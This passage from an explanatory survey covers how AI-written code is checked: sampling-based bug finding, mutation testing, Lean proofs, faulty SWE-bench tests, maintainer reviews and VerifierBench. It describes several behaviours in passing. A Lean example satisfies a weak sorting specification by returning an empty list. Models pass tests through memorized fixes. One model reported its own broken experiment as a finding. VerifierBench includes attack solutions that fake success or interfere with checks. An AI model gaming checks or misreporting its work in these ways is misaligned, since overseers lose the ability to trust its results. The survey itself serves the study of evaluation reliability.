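Sampling can also help check a particular program that has already passed its tests. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, a system that does this. In one example, the task is to decide whether three numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A contestant's program checked only that the numbers add up to 17, so it would wrongly accept 5, 4 and 8, but it passed all four of the tests shown.

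Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 72 expose this mistake, so a computer that tries inputs at random will soon hit one. The harder part is to notice that the answer is wrong. TrickCatcher proceeds in these steps:

1. Give a model the task and the program, and ask it to repair any bug it finds. Repeat this to get up to ten variants.
2. Discard the variants that fail the existing tests.
3. Have the model write a script that generates valid inputs.
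4. Run the program and the variants on each input. If any variants disagree with the program, take the most common of their differing outputs as the expected answer.

The last step ignores the majority because a model that has just read a faulty program often copies the fault, so most variants may share it. One variant that disagrees therefore outweighs nine that don't. If the program is correct, every such disagreement is a false alarm.

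Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 366 programs written by people and 151 written by AI, all of which contained a bug but had passed their tests. With ten variants, 70% to 83% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the collection. Recall was only 29% to 37%, so most of the generated inputs failed to expose the bug. With the newer DeepSeek-V3, about 90% of alarms on the AI-written programs were genuine, and recall was 44%. Current models would probably do better.

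The script in the third step matters because when the model wrote inputs directly, 40% of them broke the task's own rules, and a correct program can do anything on an invalid input. Of the variants that led to a correct alarm, 23% in one collection and 15% in the other were themselves faulty, which is possible because a faulty program can still give the right output on an input where another program fails.

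### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks how well a test suite catches faults. It takes a program that passes the suite, makes many copies with one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. ASCEND did much the same by planting defects in its simulation.

Suppose the bill splitter contains these lines:

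```python
share, spare = divmod(total, people)
return [share + 1 if i < spare else share for i in range(people)]
```

`divmod` returns the even share and the number of cents left over. Each of the first `spare` people then pays one cent more. Here are the results of two tests on the program and three mutants, for a bill of 1,000 cents and three people.

| Change | Output | Sum is 1,000 | Exactly `[334, 333, 333]` |
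|---|---|---|---|
| None | `[334, 333, 333]` | PASS | PASS |
| `share + 1` becomes `share` | `[333, 333, 333]` | FAIL | FAIL |
| `i < spare` becomes `i <= spare` | `[334, 334, 333]` | FAIL | FAIL |
| `i < spare` becomes `i > spare` | `[333, 333, 334]` | PASS | FAIL |

The test of the sum catches two of the three mutants, and the exact comparison catches all three. A test that only calls the function and ignores the result would catch none. Mutation testing is therefore a good remedy for the many agent-written tests that Banik and colleagues found to check little or nothing. It also gives more information than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking what it does. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* describes a system at Meta in which models write tests, guided by mutation scores rather than coverage.

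But the mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the program, and computing it assumes that the unchanged program is right. If Carla, the last on the list, should absorb the odd cent, the correct output for this bill is `[333, 333, 334]`, which only the last mutant returns. The exact comparison would then accept the wrong program and reject the correct output, despite its perfect mutation score.

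Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. By Rice's theorem, no tool can always recognise these mutants, so a score below 100% may not mean that a test is missing.

### Which techniques avoid solving the task

Property-based and metamorphic tests can get by without a solution. Their author must know something about what a right answer looks like, but not how to compute it. This advantage disappears if the stated property is the solution itself. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to write a property as a Python function. Its example for a sorting task is

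`return sorted(input_list) == output_list`,

which sorts the list again and compares. This is a perfectly good check, because Python's own sorting function is reliable. For a task without such a function, the model would have to write a second solution and call it a property.

In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 41% of the agent's oracles compared the output with another run or another implementation, and the rest checked a stated condition. Only comparing with another implementation requires a new solution, since methods such as metamorphic testing compare runs of the same program.

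Differential testing needs a second solution. If GCC's developers have already written it, the agent can use it with little extra work. If the agent has to write it, the task must be solved twice, and even programs written by different people tend to share some failures. Comparing ten samples means solving the task ten times with the same model, and TrickCatcher also depends on a model's attempts to write a better program. Mutation testing doesn't require another solution, but it needs tests whose expected answers came from another source.

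## What machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

All of these techniques run the program, so they cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input, but someone still has to specify what the proof must establish.

### Proving a bill splitter correct

The work has four steps:

1. Write the specification in logic.
2. Write the program.
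3. Produce a proof that the program meets the specification.
4. Have a small trusted program, called the kernel, check every step of the proof.

For the bill splitter, the specification could require that, for every bill and every group of at least one person, the shares add up to the bill and no two differ by more than one cent. The program from the mutation-testing example charges everyone an even `share`, plus one cent each for the first `spare` people. The shares therefore add up to

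spare × (share + 1) + (people − spare) × share = people × share + spare = total.

Any two shares are equal or one cent apart, which completes the proof. The proof covers bills of any size, while the property test checked 100 bills of at most 1,000 dollars.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking such proofs. Its kernel checks a proof without having to find it or trust whoever wrote it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel only checks a supplied proof about one program.

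### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof can be perfectly valid while the program is useless. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in order. In Lean, an agent could submit this:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The first line defines a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that, for every input, no number in the output is larger than any later one. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the one-line proof at the end is enough.

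The specification forgot to require the same elements. Some obvious repairs are still too weak, as these possible outputs for the input `[3, 1, 1]` show:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, same set of values | In order, each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| `[0, 0, 0]` | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| `[1, 3, 3]` | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
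| `[1, 1, 3]` | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS |

Only the last column expresses what people mean by sorting a list of numbers.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, define this kind of mistake exactly. Let P be the correct precondition, Q the correct postcondition and Q̂ the one that a model wrote. For an input x and an output y, Q̂ is *sound* if

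P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y),

and *complete* if P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y). An unsound postcondition causes false acceptances, and an incomplete one causes false rejections. "The output is in order" is complete but unsound, as `[3, 1, 1]` and `[]` show.

A specification that demands too much is easier to notice than one that demands too little, because an agent can prove the latter without anything failing. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that also allows zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it will fail and someone will probably look for the reason.

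### The case for requiring proofs

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, argues that benchmarks should require a machine-checked proof along with the code. Better tests help catch the faults test writers anticipate, but the code can still fail on any input that a finite test suite leaves out.

One example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. Java's standard version computed the middle as `(lo + hi) / 2`, and for nearly a decade nobody noticed that the sum could exceed the largest number that fits in the variable. A proof would have caught this only if it modelled that limit, because the formula is correct for ordinary whole numbers.

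Amrollahi and colleagues also measured how often models could write proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote programs for Verina and for VeriBench, another Lean benchmark. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Result | Verina, Claude | Verina, GPT | VeriBench, Claude | VeriBench, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
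| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Lean rejected the code | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

The middle row shows how weak these models were at proof, but it doesn't show that the tests had missed anything. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of those programs are probably correct.

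Later systems have largely closed this gap on Verina. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a prover built on Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. It proved or refuted the given statement in all 189 Verina tasks. EasyProver didn't have to write the programs, so the experiment wasn't quite the same. But a failed proof attempt on a small task is now much less likely to mean that the proof is beyond what current systems can do.

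The position paper's other evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists a sequence's *derangements*, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. Given `[1, 0]`, it would therefore accept `[1, 0]` itself, which moves nothing. The faulty code passed the project's tests but violated a specification that every accepted candidate must differ from the original at every position.

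The researchers did this for six bugs, using a median of 28 lines of Lean per bug, and proved that the repaired version met the specification and the faulty one didn't. These are good demonstrations, but the researchers already knew each bug when they wrote its specification, and they chose the six clearest cases from about twenty attempts. The specification for derangements is also deliberately one-sided, so a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the faulty sorting specification.

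### Progress on proofs and on specifications

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a benchmark asking for a specification, a program and a proof together can hide which one a model got wrong. In 2025, Ye and colleagues scored the three separately on the Verina tasks. Proof was clearly the hardest for OpenAI's o3, which wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the programs it was given.

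Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both programs and proofs (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025). Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. The proofs in these cases were still valid, but for a different task from the one intended.

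CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short functions, shows how hard even these specifications are to write. It accepted a model's specification only if the model could prove it equivalent to one written by a person. In CLEVER's first tests, no model completed more than one task from description to proved program. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, later gave the tasks to three coding agents and audited the benchmark. They judged 80 of the 161 human-written specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

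In the first run, CLEVER accepted only 59 of Claude's specifications. The agent attributed 66 of the failures to errors in the human-written specification, 22 to a different but defensible reading of the task, and only nine to its own specification alone. With more guidance and further attempts, Claude wrote valid specifications for 159 of the 161 tasks. The agents themselves judged validity, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work for errors. On tasks with sound human-written specifications, the best agent proved its programs correct 92.3% of the time.

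Models can now write most specifications and proofs for short functions with clear descriptions. They do worse on descriptions of whole systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a notation for systems in which several computers or processes act at once. At best, 8.6% of the specifications were correct in meaning. Only 26.6% were valid TLA+, so unfamiliarity with the notation probably explains many of the failures.

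### Seventeen million lines and a short statement

Mathematics shows how far machine-checked proof can go when everyone already agrees on the statement to be proved. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis states that every point where the zeta function equals zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers.

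According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two short files contain everything the proof claims, and 175,185 other files support them. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, has its own formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the year before, so whoever wrote the proof couldn't choose an easier statement to prove.

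A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
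- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independent checker written in Rust checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, and Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. People had to understand only the statement and the definitions behind it, which mathematicians had done long before Claude started writing, and not the 17 million lines of the proof.

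Even in mathematics, the statement being proved can be long. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers. For around 38 of these papers, the code didn't state the main theorem at all, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

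### Software with a short, agreed specification

Arithmetic on very large numbers, which many cryptographic programs need, is close to the mathematical case. One of the tasks from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. Apart from requiring that the result contain only zeros and ones, the specification is

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b).

The specification includes nothing about carrying digits, which is most of the work in the program. Proving such programs correct was difficult for the models of 2025. At least one of them solved 48% of the 62 large-number tasks in Dafny, but only 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. A short specification with a hard program and a hard proof is the best case for handing the work to an agent, because a person can read the specification and leave the rest to the kernel. The specification doesn't cover everything that matters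 in cryptography, though, because a program can return the right number and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run.

A compiler also has an agreed purpose, which is to produce a program that behaves as the source code specifies. Stating this formally requires definitions of the programming language and the processor's instructions. These definitions are long, but anyone verifying a compiler for the same language and processor can reuse them. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its compiled programs behave as the source code specifies, predates today's language models.

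An existing program can also serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for a faster version of a program and a proof that it was equivalent to the original. Such a proof extends differential testing to every input, but the faster version keeps any bug in the original.

Some requirements hardly depend on what a program is for. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* that the condition to verify is fairly straightforward for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but not for open-ended questions about code. A proof that a payment server never makes such an error is useful even if nobody has decided how long the server should keep an idempotency key.

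Business applications often lack an agreed statement of what the program should do. The bill splitter's proof is valid even if the program charges the odd cent to the wrong person. Someone could prove that the program for the manager's report adds up delivery costs correctly in every region, but the report would still leave out support calls. Some interface requirements, such as "a new customer can find the refund button", depend on people and are very hard to state in logic.

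The structure of the software also affects how hard it is to prove things about it. Ganguly and colleagues made harder tasks than Verina's by translating Rust programs into Lean, keeping the limits on the size of numbers and the ways the programs can fail. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each. Some of the statements were meant to be false, so 52.7% isn't simply a success rate. The tasks also exclude programs that keep information between calls, which a payment server must do to recognise a retry. Amrollahi and colleagues say the main open problem is building tools for multi-file, stateful and concurrent code.

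### Does a formal specification cost as much as the code?

Wentworth, who doubts that checking is generally easier than solving, argues that writing a formal specification is usually about as hard in practice as writing the code, and that this is the fundamental reason people don't use formal verification. Large-number addition is a clear counterexample to the general claim. On Verina, the median specification is four lines long and the median program is nine. But line counts are a poor measure of how much thought the writing takes, and half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong even though people wrote them for short, familiar functions.

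The 2025 results also suggest a different reason for the neglect. Models were far better at specifications than at proofs, and Bursuc and colleagues blame the human labour that verification takes. The labour needed for proofs has since fallen sharply. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to produce the roughly 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to produce a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

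As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work, so Wentworth's point about specifications matters more. It applies most strongly to software that consists mostly of rules. If a shop refunds unused goods returned within 14 days, the specification and the program must both include the same two conditions. Proving that they match would catch a typing mistake in one of them, but not a policy that should have allowed 30 days.

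Amrollahi and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that people write a benchmark's specification once and use it to test every later model. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a shop that needs one refund function can't spread the cost over many uses. The shop could have a model write the specification too, but then the same model would write both the specification and the proof. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want experts to review specifications.

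*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) shows why such a review is needed. Using a benchmark of 1,403 C programs, it gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. Some wrong programs passed verification because the model's specification was too weak or followed the faulty code. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve this.

*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) proposes a way to find such specifications. One model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another judges whether the translation and the request require the same thing. The faulty sorting specification would translate to something like "the output is in order", and a careful judge should notice that this doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements. The bill splitter's specification would translate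 to "the shares add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent". A judge who had only the request to "split the bill evenly" would probably accept that, although it doesn't specify who pays the odd cent.

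## How often tests written by professionals misjudge finished work

Experienced programmers also write tests that fail correct code and pass faulty code. Some of the best evidence of how often this happens comes from benchmarks for coding agents, where many models attempt the same tasks and human-written tests grade every attempt. Reviewers can then examine the tests and attempts by hand and count how often the tests were wrong.

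### How SWE-bench turns a merged change into a grader

SWE-bench, the collection of real bugs in Python projects, came out in 2023. Its construction is described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task starts with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 public projects. Someone had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers then merged. That change is the reference solution, and two sets of tests grade the models:

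- tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed;
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which show whether a change has broken something else.

The model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, all of which its code must pass.

This is an easy way to get tests from people who know the project well. But whoever wrote the new tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked. They had no reason to allow for other solutions, because nobody else was going to submit one.

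One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user filed an issue complaining that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, and asking for the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model fixes the diagram but gives its helper a different name, the import fails and the tests in that file don't run. Gao would record such a result as UNKNOWN, but SWE-bench counts it as a failure.

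Another task has tests that cover more than the issue does. SymPy, the mathematics library, has a function that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. For n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, zero is a solution because 17 divides 289, but the function left it out. The issue describes only this bug. The pull request that fixed it also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

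### Three reviewers for every task

OpenAI knew about such faults in 2024 and had software engineers screen the benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then widely used this version to report their models' progress.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the benchmark, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 developers checked whether each issue was clear and its tests were appropriate. Largely because of this process, Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

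In February 2026 OpenAI published a much worse result. It had picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
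| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so their 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16.4% of the 500. That is well above the estimate from Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

This way of choosing tasks was also much better at finding false rejections than false acceptances. If a task's tests are so loose that an incomplete fix passes, a model may seem to solve the task every time, so the task never enters the sample.

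Even a careful reviewer can miss that a test is too strict, because noticing it requires thinking of a valid solution that differs from the one the project merged. Someone who has just read a fix with a function called `get_annotation` may not think of a fix without it. By 2026, auditors could look at many attempts by capable models, including correct ones that had failed the tests.

Some models passed the faulty tests because they had memorized the answer. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

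A pass obtained this way is poor evidence that the model could fix a bug it hadn't seen before, though it isn't a false acceptance, since the code may well do what the task requires. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but it also takes them from the history of existing projects. A model's code must pass the new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

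OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups of reviewers examined the flagged tasks in parallel.

In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which often clears up what the description leaves unclear. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

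In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks this closely, so more may be broken.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds. The examples from the bill splitter are illustrations.

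| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a helper named `spread_remainder`, which the request never mentions | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The request is to "split the bill evenly", and the tests expect the payer to absorb the odd cent | False rejection of other even splits |
| Low-coverage tests | The only test splits 900 cents among three people | False acceptance |
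| Misleading prompt | The request gives the odd cent to the first person, and the tests give it to the payer | False rejection of code that follows the request |

If a test for a bill-splitting app is too strict because it requires a particular name for a helper function, the fix is to loosen the test, since the name doesn't affect users. If the prompt is underspecified, the test may match exactly what the app's owner wanted, and the fix is to add the missing rule to the request. A misleading prompt can also cause a false acceptance, when a program doesn't follow the request but happens to pass the tests. The engineers often gave one task several labels.

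Models pass some broken tasks, so these tasks don't only lower scores. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Some of these passes were probably incomplete fixes that the tests missed, and in others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement. Memorized solutions probably explain fewer of them than on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI's earlier checks had found much less memorization on this benchmark.

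OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It blames the origin of the tasks more than the people who wrote the tests. Issues and pull requests come out of long discussions between contributors, who don't need the written description to contain everything. OpenAI would prefer benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Other benchmarks have similar faults, and researchers found some of them while screening tasks for VerifierBench.

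### Why stronger models expose faulty tests

OpenAI also points out that faulty tests are easier to find than they were a short time ago, because capable models can inspect descriptions, tests and attempts on a scale that used to be too expensive. Higher scores help too, because broken tasks make up a larger share of a strong model's failures, and anyone who reads through those failures will soon notice that something is wrong with the tests. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound tasks and 10 that reject nearly every valid solution. A weak model solves 45 of the sound tasks and fails 55 tasks in total, of which 10, or 18%, are broken. A strong model solves 85 and fails 15, of which 10, or 67%, are broken.

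Loose tests don't show up this way, because a stronger model passes them too. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro also differed most on these tests. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The agents helped with the audit, but they probably overlooked many of the tests that let unfinished work through.

These agents could also examine existing tests and other models' attempts, which an agent that has just written a new program usually doesn't have.

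### Would the maintainers have merged it?

To find out what the tests in SWE-bench Verified let through, METR recruited four people in March 2026 who maintain projects in the benchmark. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, which produces documentation; and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether to merge each one or request revisions.

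The maintainers didn't know which changes came from people. The changes they reviewed included 47 of the original human ones, which serve as the benchmark's reference solutions. All 47 pass the benchmark's tests, and the projects had merged them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them on a second look. On average, they rated the 47 as 90% of the way to a change they would merge.

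METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 34.9 points above the unadjusted rate. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

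The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

METR had used a similar method in August 2025, in the small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that found no submission ready to merge. That study, *Research Update*, covers 18 tasks from two projects, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. Only four of the 15 submissions they examined had passed the maintainers' tests. One of the four still didn't implement the main function correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of these four ready to merge. The later study covers 95 tasks and five models, and its reviewers are maintainers of the projects.

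### Style and function

A maintainer may reject working code because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour aren't expected to catch. If all the rejections were of this kind, we could learn little from METR's result about how reliably the tests show whether a program works.

METR asked the maintainers for their main reason for rejecting a change, and they gave all three of the possible answers: it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't do what the issue asked. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many tasks that had previously failed, but with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes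 industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors caused a considerable share of the rejections.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as successful if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being merged. About 85% of the human originals met this standard. A few complaints about style should rarely make working code fail it, yet the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Minor quibbles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

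The objection is still partly right. A clumsy function that puts the type in the diagram does what the user asked, so passing it is a false acceptance only if the task was to produce code the project could keep. METR's 24 points include rejections of working but clumsy code as well as code that didn't work, so they overstate how often the tests passed code that didn't work.

METR made its review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the only fault shared by all four passing submissions in the earlier study.

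### How far the results go

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes, which covered 27 issues, and they accepted a change for only one issue. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks have serious faults.

Part of the explanation may be that the two organisations measured different things. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests or description were unfair to valid solutions, while METR's reviewers asked whether a particular rejected change was good enough to merge. A change that fails an unfair test, such as the one that requires `get_annotation`, may also be wrong. METR's sample was small, wasn't random and came from only three of the 12 projects. OpenAI's evidence on false rejections is stronger because its reviewers examined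 many more tasks.

The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the change, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human changes.

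The models are also old. The newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025, and the oldest dates from mid-2024. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, a METR researcher, has pointed out that even a tenfold gap in performance closes quickly at the current pace of progress. The data are too uncertain to show whether the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing. METR found that merge rates had risen more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

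### Two models that tie until people grade them

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra's work averaged 65% and Fable 5.2's averaged 82%. None of the six models met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task.

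An earlier round had the opposite pattern. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the index at the time, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Graders check the model's work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share of requirements met. A score of 65% is a failure, because Epoch AI would reject the work or send it back if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. People make much the same mistake when they treat every failure on a broken benchmark task as a limit of the model.

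This comparison is only indirect evidence about tests of code. The October round had just 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task and now partly automates it. But in the November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent that has to decide whether its own code is finished may have the same bias.

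## What happens when an agent writes the pass-or-fail check

People who knew the projects well wrote the tests in those audits. A coding agent that has just finished a task often has to write its own check from the same request and files. VerifierBench (Yin et al., October 2026) measures how well agents do this, and is the most direct test so far of the claim that writing a good check takes much of the knowledge needed to write the solution.

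### The tasks and the hidden solutions

The agent receives the same instruction and environment as a solver would, and must write a verifier for the task. It doesn't see the benchmark's own verifier or the solutions that its verifier will judge. It can write its own solutions and try its verifier on them, which Yin and colleagues call self-testing. The researchers then run the finished verifier on all the hidden solutions for that task.

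The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and cover three kinds of work:

- In 95 *tool-call* tasks, a solution is a list of function calls, such as the calls that cancel five restaurant bookings. The verifier checks the functions and their arguments.
- In 80 *state* tasks, a solution is a series of actions in a simulated bank, shop or set of apps. The verifier checks the actions or what they left in the database.
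- In 47 *code* tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a solution is a change to a Python project.

There are 4,993 hidden solutions in four groups.

| Group | Number | Right result | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | PASS | One accepted solution per task |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | PASS | 840 with cosmetic changes, 504 that reach the goal in a different way |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | FAIL | Unfinished work, a missing step, a slightly wrong value, or damage to something else |
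| Attacks | 798 | FAIL | Faked signs of success, interference with the check, or use of a gap in it |

If the bill splitter may return any fair split, `[333, 334, 333]` would be a valid variant of `[334, 333, 333]`, and `[333, 333, 333]` would be an ordinary error.

### Checking the benchmark's own verifiers

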